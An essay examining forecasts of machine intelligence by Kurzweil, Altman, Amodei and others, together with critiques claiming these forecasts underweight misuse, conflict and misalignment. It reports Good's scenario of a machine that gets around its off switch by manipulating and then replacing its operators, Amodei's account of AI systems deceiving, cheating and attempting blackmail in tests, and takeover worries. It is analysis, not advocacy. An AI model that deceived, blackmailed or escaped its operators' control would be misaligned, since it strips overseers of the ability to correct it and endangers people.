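# Optimistic forecasts of machine intelligence and the criticism that they underweight conflict, misuse and failure

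## What do optimistic forecasts of machine intelligence claim?

Since the 1960s, mathematicians, engineers and inventors have published forecasts that machines will match human intelligence within a few decades and then surpass it. The optimistic forecasts also claim that life will become much better as a result. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and a researcher at Google, has made the best-known forecast of this kind. More recently, the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have written essays making similar forecasts.

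Some critics, beginning with the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000, accept much of the optimists' timing but dispute the outcome. They argue that the optimists underweight danger, giving it less room, less probability or less influence on the conclusion than the evidence supports. Other sceptics think that such machines will never arrive. That is a separate dispute, though if they are right, most of the argument about outcomes no longer applies.

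### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do about everything a human mind can do. Forecasters interpret "about everything" differently, so a predicted date for AGI means little without the forecaster's definition. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil uses the Turing test, which a machine passes when people cannot tell its written conversation from a human's. He has a bet on the test with Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, under rules he describes as much harder than the usual ones. He also points out that a machine able to pass would have to hide some of its abilities, since instant answers to any mathematical problem would reveal that it was not human. A machine that reaches AGI by this definition is therefore already far ahead of the best humans in most fields.

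That brings it close to superintelligence, a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. One way to get there is an intelligence explosion, in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, in rapid succession.

"Singularity" has two senses that people often confuse. Kurzweil means a period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who did much to popularise the word, meant the point at which people must discard their models of the future because something more intelligent than they are is shaping it. The two senses conflict, because Kurzweil extends his curves to 2045 and writes at length about life afterwards, which nobody is able to do under Vinge's definition. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil answered that physicists reason usefully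 about the inside of black holes although nobody has been in one.

### The forecasts from Good to Kurzweil

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

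The argument does not establish how fast the explosion would be. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, progress can slow and level off. It continues only if each improvement leads, on average, to at least one more.

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary maker James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually omit this condition. The condition is also strange, because Good expected the builders to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself.

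*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Good as already saying in 1959 that the intelligence explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 Good explained that an off switch might not help, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. By 1998 he had changed his mind about the opening sentence of his own paper. In a biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Turing had said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

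In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Hans Moravec (2004), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how he estimated when low-priced computers would match the brain's processing power. In the mid-1980s he started with the retina, because roboticists already had programs that did a similar job, and estimated that its detection of edges and motion was equivalent to a billion computer operations per second. Scaling up by the number of neurons gave him 10 trillion operations per second for the whole brain. He then extrapolated the historical fall in the price of computing and found that a $10,000 machine would reach that figure in 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, since neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and the requirement rose tenfold to 100 trillion. Prices had meanwhile begun to fall faster, so the date for a $1,000 machine was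 still about 2030.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, but his view of the outcome is harder to classify. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying in the same year that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but that people have very little choice but to build them, because only a large and competent culture can survive the plagues and asteroids that will come sooner or later. Moravec hoped to preserve the culture, and was fairly relaxed about the prospect of machines carrying it on instead of biological humans.

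Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that become intelligent, large networks that become intelligent together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He accepted Good's idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence but thought that Good had shied away from its worst consequences. Such a machine, he argued, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought the time afterwards could be "pretty bad", with the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility. He still described himself as a technological optimist,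 and imagined a world of benevolent gods as another possible outcome.

Kurzweil stands out among them for his confidence about both timing and outcome. In 1999 he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2005 he repeated that date and set the singularity at 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In 2024 he kept both dates. Before the singularity he expected three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, by which he mainly meant AI; he and Joy both abbreviate the three as GNR. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an article in the magazine The Futurist, he predicted that they would end hunger, poverty, pollution and illness as we know it, and let people live as long as they choose. He expects people to merge with the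 machines through links between brain and computer, so they would gain intelligence themselves and have no rival to fear. He discusses dangers, including in a chapter of his 2024 book, but expects the benefits to outweigh them.

By 2024 Kurzweil could point to language models (programs that produce text after training on huge amounts of it) that passed bar exams and turned plain English into computer code. In July 2026 Altman said "we are now in the singularity". He also said that he saw one long exponential with no single tipping point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's sense of "singularity" than to Vinge's. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Both Altman and Clark help to run companies that sell AI systems.

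### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his predicted dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance helps to make the next.

1. Engineers design new computers with the help of the computers they already have.
2. Better computers make that design work easier, so the size of the next improvement depends on how good the present machines are.
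3. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. If *x* is the amount of computing that a dollar buys, and its growth per year is *kx* for some constant *k*, then *x* doubles every (ln 2)/*k* years, however large it has already become.
4. When one kind of hardware reaches its limits, another takes over. Moore's law, the observation that engineers keep fitting more transistors onto a chip, is on this view one stretch of a longer trend.
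5. Other fields join the trend as they come to depend on information. Kurzweil cites the cost of reading a person's genome, which has fallen by about 99.997 per cent since 2005.

He claims this only for the aggregate. He says nobody can predict which company or chip will win, just as nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, although the gas as a whole follows simple laws. He thinks most people miss the trend because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so they assume the current pace of change will continue.

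In the 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book came out. That is about 13.5 doublings in some 18 years, or one every 16 months, which is also the figure he gives. This is slower than the pace he reported in 2005, when he said that price-performance and similar measures were doubling about every year. At that pace, computing power per dollar would have grown by a factor of about 262,000 in 18 years.

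At one doubling every 16 months, a dollar in 2029 would buy about 13 times as much computing as in 2024, and in 2045 about 55,000 times as much. This pace also explains how forecasters can name a decade while knowing little about the brain. In 2005 Kurzweil put the brain at 10 quadrillion calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's later figure, but a factor of a hundred is fewer than seven doublings, or about nine years. Machine intelligence also needs the right program, which cheaper hardware does not provide. In 2005 Kurzweil expected engineers to get that program by working out how the brain does it, with help from brain scanners that were themselves improving exponentially.

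Doubling at a steady pace never produces an infinite rate of change. Some readers have taken Kurzweil to predict one, and his wording in 2005 encouraged that reading. He wrote that the whole twentieth century had achieved about twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and that people would make another twenty years of progress in only fourteen years, then the same again in only seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess continues the series literally, with each doubling taking half as long as the last: 14 years, 7, 3.5, 1.75 and so on. By the fifteenth step a doubling takes roughly eight hours, which Bess calls absurd. If the series continued without end, its infinitely many doublings would take a total of 14 / (1 − ½) = 28 years.

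| Doublings completed | Years elapsed at one doubling every 16 months | Years elapsed if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 | 14 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 21 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 27.1 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 27.97 |
| 15 | 20 | 27.999 |
| 30 | 40 | less than a second short of 28 |

The middle column covers the price of computing and the right-hand column covers technical progress in general, but the more important difference is in their shapes. The middle column can continue indefinitely, whereas the right-hand column never gets past year 28, however many doublings it includes.

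Kurzweil's other figures in the same passage show that he also had exponential growth in mind for progress in general. He says there that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Counting back from 2000, the decades contribute 10 years of progress, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, which adds up to nearly 20 for the twentieth century. Counting forward, they contribute 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240, which adds up to 20,460. Both totals match his. If the rate grows smoothly, successive periods of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The first two are close to his fourteen and seven, but after that each period is well over half as long as the one before, and the periods never converge on a final date. Kurzweil confirmed this in 2024, when he wrote that the singularity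 is a metaphor and that he does not suggest rates of change will become infinite.

Bess has a better objection, which does not depend on the literal reading. Exponential processes in the physical world come to an end. The chain reaction in an atomic bomb, for example, doubles many times until it has used up its fuel or blown it apart. Kurzweil would answer with step 4 above, that the trend in computing goes back to the electromechanical machines of the 1880s and so has already continued through several changes of hardware. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that it will continue through another. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 relies on the trend more than his forecast for 2029 does, because it needs nearly sixteen doublings after 2024 rather than fewer than four.

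### What the law leaves out

Kurzweil plots computations per second per constant dollar. If the law holds exactly, we can use his graph to estimate what a given amount of computing will cost in 2035, but not to predict who will buy it, what they will do with it, or whether the machines will do what their owners want. Computing would become cheaper for blackmailers as well as for hospitals.

The claim that the outcome will be good therefore needs a further premise. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil writes that he expects the creative and constructive uses of the new technologies to dominate, "as I believe they do today". This inference from the past may well be sound, but the doubling trends don't support it, and a reader can accept every figure in the tables and still reject it.

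Bess complains that Kurzweil's history has no sense of the tragic. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came very close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kurzweil's price curve shows no sign of the crisis, but if war had come, there might have been nobody left to extend the curve. We would see decades of steady technical progress if such disasters were unlikely, but also if the world had just been lucky.

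The critics have three kinds of danger in mind. Misuse is deliberate harm done with a machine that works as designed, as when a fraudster phones pensioners and pretends to be their bank. Conflict is war, arms racing or reckless competition between states or firms over advanced machines. On a small scale, it resembles two bus companies on the same route whose drivers speed to reach each stop first, although both would prefer to go slower. A failure mode is a way a machine causes harm that neither its maker nor its user intended, as when a satnav sends a lorry down a lane too narrow for it.

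Real cases can combine conflict, misuse and failure. A bus company that skips brake tests to keep up with a rival, for example, has let competition cause a failure. But the three need different remedies. Better locks and policing help against fraudsters but not against a faulty satnav. Writers on superintelligence worry most about misalignment, a type of failure in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. I. J. Good was already addressing misalignment when he made it a condition that the machine be docile.

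## Do the forecasters leave out the dangers?

Critics who say that the optimists underweight danger may mean that the forecasters don't mention it, that they mention it without estimating how likely or how large it is, or that they estimate it without changing their dates or the outcome they expect. We can check a forecast for each of these problems.

Nearly all the leading optimists mention danger, and some write about it at length. But they rarely estimate its probability, and until the autumn of 2026 it had very little effect on the dates they forecast.

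### Kurzweil's chapters on peril

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gives the dangers a chapter called "The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR". It runs from page 391 to page 426, or 36 of about 488 pages of main text (7 per cent). Judging by the headings in the table of contents, about half of the chapter concerns remedies. Pages 391 to 407 cover the benefits and dangers of the three technologies, along with stranger threats, such as somebody switching off our world if it is a simulation. The other 19 pages cover defences, regulation and relinquishment, which means giving up a line of research because it is dangerous, as Joy had proposed in 2000. "Unfriendly" AI, the danger that most worries later writers on superintelligence, shares six pages with decentralisation, energy supply and civil liberties.

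The next chapter, in which Kurzweil answers his critics, is much longer, at 58 pages. Its headings list fourteen criticisms, most of them reasons to think that the machines will never arrive or will never have minds, for example that software improves too slowly or that the brain relies on quantum effects. Only one, about the gap between rich and poor, is mainly about who gains and who loses, and he deals with it in about a page. This emphasis made sense at the time, because many critics in 2005, as Kurzweil recalls in the 2024 book, thought his dates too early or the singularity impossible. But it meant that he argued much less with people who expected the technology and feared it than with people who doubted it.

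In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the chapter "Peril" runs from page 267 to page 286, which is 20 of 292 pages, again 7 per cent. The chapter "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better" takes up 84. Kurzweil uses "Peril" to discuss nuclear weapons, biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI in turn, and under AI he covers both misuse and misalignment. It is the seventh of eight chapters, followed only by a six-page dialogue. A reader will therefore have finished the chapters on jobs and health before reaching the one on what could prevent the good results, though this order doesn't show that Kurzweil treated danger as an afterthought.

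Page shares are a crude measure, partly because they depend on what we count. If we count only the 11 pages of the 2005 book whose headings are about dangers alone, the share falls to 2 per cent. If we count the whole chapter and five pages on warfare from an earlier one, with headings that include nanoweapons and smart weapons, it rises to 8 per cent. We also have no correct share to compare these figures with. One sentence in a leaflet is enough to tell a patient that one in ten people die during an operation, and the patient will probably give that sentence more weight than the rest of the leaflet.

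Whether the dangers change a forecast matters more than whether it mentions them, and they change Kurzweil's very little. His dates are the same in both books. In the introduction to the 2024 book, he writes that people cannot comprehend such a radical change with their present intelligence, but that they will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt. If he is right, people will be intelligent enough to handle each new danger when it arises. But cheaper computing could make separate machines more intelligent before it does the same for people.

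The premise therefore depends on people merging with the machines. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts that they will. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to a similar prediction by Altman, he uses chess as his example. For a short period after computers began beating people, a person and a computer working together could beat a computer alone, but eventually the person added nothing. He thinks other work, including medical diagnosis, is going the same way.

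The comparison is imperfect because a player who takes a computer's advice has not merged with it, whereas Kurzweil imagines layers of artificial neurons that extend the player's brain. But the same difficulty arises in his scenario. He expects the artificial layers to supply millions of times as much computing power as biology does, so the original brain would do less than a millionth of the combined computing. It is not obvious why that person's wishes would still decide what the whole system does.

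### Amodei's two essays

Amodei wrote about the benefits and the dangers in separate essays, fifteen months apart. He begins *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), the essay on the benefits, by explaining that he talks a lot about risks because he sees them as the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. He thinks most people underestimate both how good and how bad the results of AI could be. He chose to write about the good results because he thinks people need hope as well as fear to motivate them. He also thought a detailed picture would contribute more to the discussion than a cautious and abstract one.

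Amodei describes how the world might look "if everything goes right", so most of the essay is a conditional forecast. The probability of that world is the probability that things go right multiplied by the probability that such a world follows if they do. Amodei writes almost entirely about the second probability. Even if he were certain that the good world would follow, a one-in-four chance that things go wrong would lower its probability to 75 per cent.

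He prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI and uses it for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. His best-known prediction is that such systems would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

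1. Much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, that give researchers new ways to measure living things or intervene in them.
2. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that they depend on talent more than on luck.
3. Many of the discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.
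4. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of very able machine biologists could work on many at once and make them at least ten times as fast.
5. A hundredfold increase is unlikely, because cells take time to grow, animal experiments take months, and some discoveries do have to wait for others.

Amodei carefully accounts for the delays that experiments, poor data and clinical trials would cause. But he assumes that everything goes right, so he makes no allowance for a war that destroys the laboratories or an engineered epidemic that kills the staff.

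He partly drops that assumption when he turns to politics. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favour health, and he points out that better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats. He says the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI, block its rivals' access to advanced chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they join. Mowshowitz says Amodei spends most of the essay waving away the important concerns. That is fair about misalignment, since Amodei simply imagines machines that work for people, but less fair about conflict, where he doubts that the outcome he wants will happen.

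The later essay is about what could go wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as a sequel and reported that Amodei thinks governments, technology companies and the public vastly underestimate the dangers. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. It can take ten actions for every one that another country takes. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about, and gives five answers:

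- the new country might have hostile aims of its own;
- it might follow orders, and terrorists might hire some of its people;
- a dictator or a company might control it and use it to seize power;
- it might be peaceful but put most other people out of work, or concentrate wealth in very few hands;
- the speed of change might destabilise societies in ways that nobody has foreseen.

The first danger on Amodei's list is misalignment. The next two are misuse on a small and a very large scale, and a seizure of power across borders would also be a form of conflict. The list also includes unemployment and unforeseen side effects, which fall largely outside the three dangers the critics stress, so it is in one respect broader than theirs. Amodei also ranks AI companies among those who might misuse AI to gain power, below the Chinese Communist Party, the leading democracies and other undemocratic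 states with large data centres. He admits that this is awkward for the head of an AI company to say.

Amodei estimates that a biological attack could kill millions of people and that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He is substantially more worried about large, established powers than about lone attackers. But he gives no overall probability that things go badly, and warns that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He calls misalignment a real risk with a "measurable" probability, but gives no figure. He thinks humanity's odds are good, which could mean a 60 or a 99 per cent chance of success.

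The dangers do not change his dates either. In January 2026 he still thought powerful AI might be one or two years away. His earliest date had moved from 2026 to about 2027, but he does not attribute the delay to danger. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that other companies would continue, and that authoritarian countries would continue if all the companies in democracies stopped. He thought a slight slowdown was possible, though, if democracies denied autocracies the necessary chips and used the resulting lead to be careful.

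Amodei's two essays together answer the charge that he leaves out danger. Mowshowitz, who has been hard on Amodei, judged in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the later essay was entirely consistent with what Amodei had said and done before. A defender could say that Amodei has divided his subject, covering the benefits in one essay and the dangers in the other.

The later essay weakens that defence by changing some of the claims in the earlier one. In 2024 Amodei expected that even after AI could do 90 per cent of a job, people would stay employed by doing much more of the remaining 10 per cent, and that this would stop working only in the long run. In 2026 he describes the same mechanism but bets "pretty strongly" against the labour market adjusting in the usual way, because AI is improving quickly across so many kinds of mental work and companies soon fix its remaining weaknesses.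 In 2024 he also hoped that if democracies controlled the strongest AI, it might favour democracy everywhere. In 2026 he adds that the democracies might use the same tools against their own citizens.

The benefits and dangers also share some causes. In the earlier essay, machine biologists cure diseases and extend life. In the later one, a similar machine helps a person with little training turn a virus into a weapon, and attempts to make people more intelligent also make some of them unstable or hungry for power. We therefore can't estimate the benefits and dangers separately and subtract one from the other. Amodei himself says that precautions against one danger can make another worse. Time spent on making AI safe may let an autocracy get ahead, and a government that watches everyone to stop bioterrorism may become a tyranny. So *Machines of Loving Grace* was incomplete as a forecast. Amodei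 said that it described only the case in which things go right, but its most quotable predictions are easy to repeat without that condition.

### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) is much shorter, at about 1,600 words. He writes that the take-off has already started. He expected systems capable of original insights in 2026, and said that robots able to do tasks in the physical world might follow in 2027. He predicts that intelligence and energy will become so abundant in the 2030s that people can in theory have anything else, but he adds "and good governance" in brackets. Readers can easily miss this large condition, as they can Good's requirement that the machine be docile.

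Altman spends roughly a seventh of the essay on what he calls serious challenges. That is twice the share in Kurzweil's books, but Altman's treatment is far thinner, which is another reason not to judge coverage by page counts. He proposes first solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably learn and do what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available without concentrating it too much in any one person, company or country. He accepts that "some things will go really wrong" but expects people to learn and adapt. He also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. He does not mention war, terrorism or crime.

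Some critics have overstated what is missing. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) described the main thesis of Altman's essay as AI being "all upside", which is plainly wrong, because Altman predicts serious mistakes and mass job losses. Mowshowitz makes a better criticism, that Altman's plan for solving alignment amounts to "solve alignment". Altman gives alignment one sentence and does not suggest how to achieve it or say that it could be hard.

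More than half of that sentence is about social media feeds, which Altman offers as an example of misaligned AI because they keep people scrolling against their own long-term preferences. It is a poor example of the problem that worries most researchers. As Mowshowitz points out, a feed that keeps people scrolling does what the company wants, so it may not be misaligned. The forecaster Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, is more worried that nobody will be able to give a superintelligence any chosen goal, short-term or long-term. Jeffrey Ladish, another safety researcher, defended Altman's focus on long-term goals while calling him wildly optimistic. He argued that anyone who can give a machine a long-term goal has already solved the more basic problem of giving it a goal.

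Even if researchers solve alignment, Altman's proposals may conflict with each other. He wants AI systems to act on what people collectively want, and he also wants individual users to have a lot of freedom. Mowshowitz asks who decides what the collective wants, and what happens when a user wants something else. Altman answers that society should set broad limits and start discussing them soon, but he doesn't propose any. Mowshowitz concedes that Altman may have good reason to keep quiet, because the world isn't yet rich enough for the new policies Altman has in mind, and anyone who names a painful trade-off before it is necessary will come under attack from all sides.

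If many people have superintelligence, no single company or government can use it to dominate everyone else, but more people can use it to do harm. In his 2026 essay, Amodei argues that mass murder is rare partly because the people with the skill to commit it seldom have the desire, and that AI could give the skill to people who have only the desire. Altman recommends spreading the technology but does not discuss this problem.

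Altman is confident because he thinks people can adapt to almost anything, as they did when they found new kinds of work after the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz replies that people can't adapt to something that kills them, or successfully compete with something far more capable than they are. They disagree largely about which mistakes people can recover from. Altman's approach is reasonable if the worst mistakes resemble a badly designed product or a wave of redundancies, which society can correct afterwards, but an irreversible mistake would leave no opportunity to learn from it. Altman gives no reason to think that all the mistakes will be recoverable. The industrial revolution doesn't provide one, because its machines could not take over the management of the factories.

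Alex Komoroske, a former Google product manager who runs a company called Common Tools, says in Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* that Altman leaves out a different question, how companies will distribute the technology and who will control it. A system such as ChatGPT keeps memories of its users, and a company that earns more the more people use its product has a reason to make the system tell them what they like to hear. He predicts that over time the system will also steer them towards whatever benefits the company. He thinks the people at OpenAI mean well but that their intentions will not be enough to prevent this.

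Altman does say that superintelligence should not be too concentrated in any one company, so Komoroske is wrong if he means that Altman ignores the subject. But Altman runs the company with the leading consumer product, and he does not say what OpenAI would give up to prevent such concentration. Komoroske accepts that a few firms may have to run the large models because of the cost, but he makes a concrete proposal that users should own their personal data and memories and be able to move them freely between providers. This would make it easier to leave a company that abused its position, but it would do little to stop a state from using its own models for surveillance or war.

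Fortune (2026) reported in July that Altman was looking beyond superintelligence and, for the first time in over a decade, considering what he might do next. The report came soon after a breach involving OpenAI's systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

### Andreessen's rejection of the dangers

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published two essays in 2023 that are often cited as the extreme case of optimism. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he argues that the fear of machines killing people is a category error. He says living things have goals because they evolved in a struggle to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code and will no more come to life than a toaster will. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), he lists the idea of existential risk among the enemies of progress and says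 that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

Even Andreessen accepts some of the dangers. He agrees that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, but answers that most of what they would do is already illegal and that the authorities can use AI for defence. He says the greatest risk is that China will achieve global dominance in AI. He dismisses misalignment and thinks misuse is manageable, but he takes conflict seriously enough to treat it as a reason to develop AI faster, which is the opposite of what most of the critics conclude from the dangers.

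His argument against misalignment is weak, because a system can cause harm in pursuit of a goal without being alive. A chess program has no instinct for survival and still protects its king, since losing the king loses the game. Amodei considers a similar argument, that a robot vacuum cleaner would never turn murderous because nothing could give it that impulse. He replies that developers have already seen AI systems deceive people, cheat and attempt blackmail in tests. He also disagrees with people at the other extreme, who think that training will inevitably make powerful systems seek power. He thinks they have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof.

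### Figures for benefits and adjectives for dangers

| Forecast | Dangers the forecaster discusses | Estimate of danger | Effect on dates | Effect on expected outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Misuse, misalignment and others | Benefits will outweigh it | None | Small |
| Amodei, 2024 | Mainly autocracy and conflict | None | None | Less confidence about peace and democracy |
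| Amodei, 2026 | Five categories | Sizes for some, no overall probability | None | Odds are good, but disaster is possible |
| Altman, 2025 | Misalignment, concentration of power, job losses | None | None | Small |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Misalignment, misuse, Chinese dominance | Dismisses misalignment | A reason to go faster | Small |

These forecasters all use numbers elsewhere, but they mostly describe the dangers in words. Kurzweil gives the fall in the price of computing to three significant figures. Amodei estimates a tenfold increase in the rate of biological discovery, and in his later essay he recalls suggesting that economies might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year. Altman reports that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and 0.000085 gallons of water.

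Forecasters have a reasonable case for describing the dangers in words rather than numbers. They can extend the yearly trend in the price of computing, but they have no past superintelligences from which to calculate how often one goes wrong. A made-up percentage might mislead people more than calling the risk "serious". But some of the benefits have no track record either. Amodei had no past "countries of geniuses" to study, yet he estimated how much one would speed up biology and warned readers that he was guessing. He could have made an equally rough guess about disaster.

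Amodei does give one figure that looks like an estimate of danger. He writes that by mid-2025, according to his company's measurements, language models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to making biological weapons. The figure measures how much the models help, not how likely an attack is. Tripling would raise a one-in-a-million chance of success to three in a million, or a one-in-fifty chance to three in fifty. To estimate the number of successful attacks, we would need to know the starting chance and how many people will try.

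In September 2026 concern about the dangers also began to affect how fast some forecasters wanted AI to advance. Amodei, who had called a substantial slowdown untenable in January, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked AI companies to coordinate the speed of their progress. Altman said he agreed.

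## Can defences keep pace with misuse?

Bill Joy's argument about misuse grew out of a conversation with Kurzweil at a technology conference in autumn 1998, which he recalls in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle were arguing about whether people would turn into robots or merge with them, which Searle thought impossible because robots could not be conscious. Joy, who was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, was more struck by Kurzweil's claim that such robots were close. He respected Kurzweil and had always thought of such robots as science fiction.

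Kurzweil gave Joy part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication. Joy thought it described a utopia and felt sure that Kurzweil "had to be understating the dangers". The passage that troubled him most described people becoming so dependent on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. So Kurzweil's book already included danger when this dispute began.

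Joy accepted most of the engineering. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to run out in about 2010, but new work on electronic components the size of single molecules changed his mind. He now thought that the computers of 2030 could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would be enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had predicted. His case for alarm about GNR runs roughly as follows:

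1. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Anyone who wants to misuse GNR technologies will need only knowledge.
2. Companies are developing these technologies for profit, and people can copy knowledge freely, so it will spread.
3. The products can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, whereas an engineered germ or a tiny robot can multiply after somebody releases it.
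4. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to do harm on a scale that used to take a state.
5. Defences will not be ready in time, and developing them could be as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic response. He based his picture of the attacker on *The White Plague*, a novel in which a molecular biologist goes insane after his family is murdered and releases a plague. Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist. The novel's biologist was already trained, unlike the attacker Amodei worries about.

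Joy's case against defences is the weakest part of his argument. On the missile shield proposed by the Reagan administration, he quotes the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defences might, at vast expense, let through only a few per cent of the missiles, but that a shield for the whole country was nonsense. Joy also objects to a plan by Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, for a kind of immune system to protect all living things from dangerous self-copying machines, because nothing could stop the system from attacking the living things instead. He then says that defences against engineered germs face similar difficulties, but he gives no example, and it is hard to see why they should. A vaccine protects against a germ and has no comparable way of destroying the biosphere.

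### Kurzweil's answer and the computer virus

Kurzweil (2000) replied that October in *Promise and Peril*. He says he shares Joy's concerns, helped bring them to Joy's attention, and often defends Joy against people who call the dangers impossible. He agrees that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make a germ more destructive than an atomic bomb. Joy also quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a nearly 50% chance of failure and is one of the few probabilities that any of the optimists has offered.

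The two men differed over the remedy. Kurzweil wanted engineers to give up a few narrow capabilities, such as building machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and to keep the rest. Regulators would oversee the work, the police would use computers to watch for misuse, and each technology would get its own "immune" response. For example, he described nanorobots that have to fetch the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server, so whoever runs the server can stop them from multiplying. He conceded that this is impossible in biology, where living things carry their own instructions.

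Three years later Kurzweil put the general claim more strongly. CIO's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes him as saying that the sophistication and power of defences "will grow along with the dangers", and that "This is a race, and there is no alternative." But if defences grow only as fast as the dangers, an attacker who starts ahead stays ahead, so he needs a reason to think defenders will usually be in front.

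Kurzweil's evidence is the computer virus, a self-replicating program that did not exist a few decades earlier. When viruses first appeared, people feared that increasingly sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they spread through. Kurzweil writes that the defences have been "largely effective", and that the damage is "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit from computers and communication links. He gives no source for either the damage or the benefit.

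Joy, who had worked on computer networks for much of the previous 25 years, had already considered this case and set it aside. He wrote that runaway copying in a network can at worst disable a machine or bring down the network, while runaway copying of germs or tiny robots could do substantial damage in the physical world. Kurzweil was therefore testing his claim on the example that Joy thought least worrying. The test is still worth repeating because it is the only one in the exchange that involves a number.

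### The virus test with current figures

Victims reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, in just over a million complaints, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Internet-enabled fraud accounted for 85 per cent of these losses. The largest single item was investment scams, at $8.6 billion.

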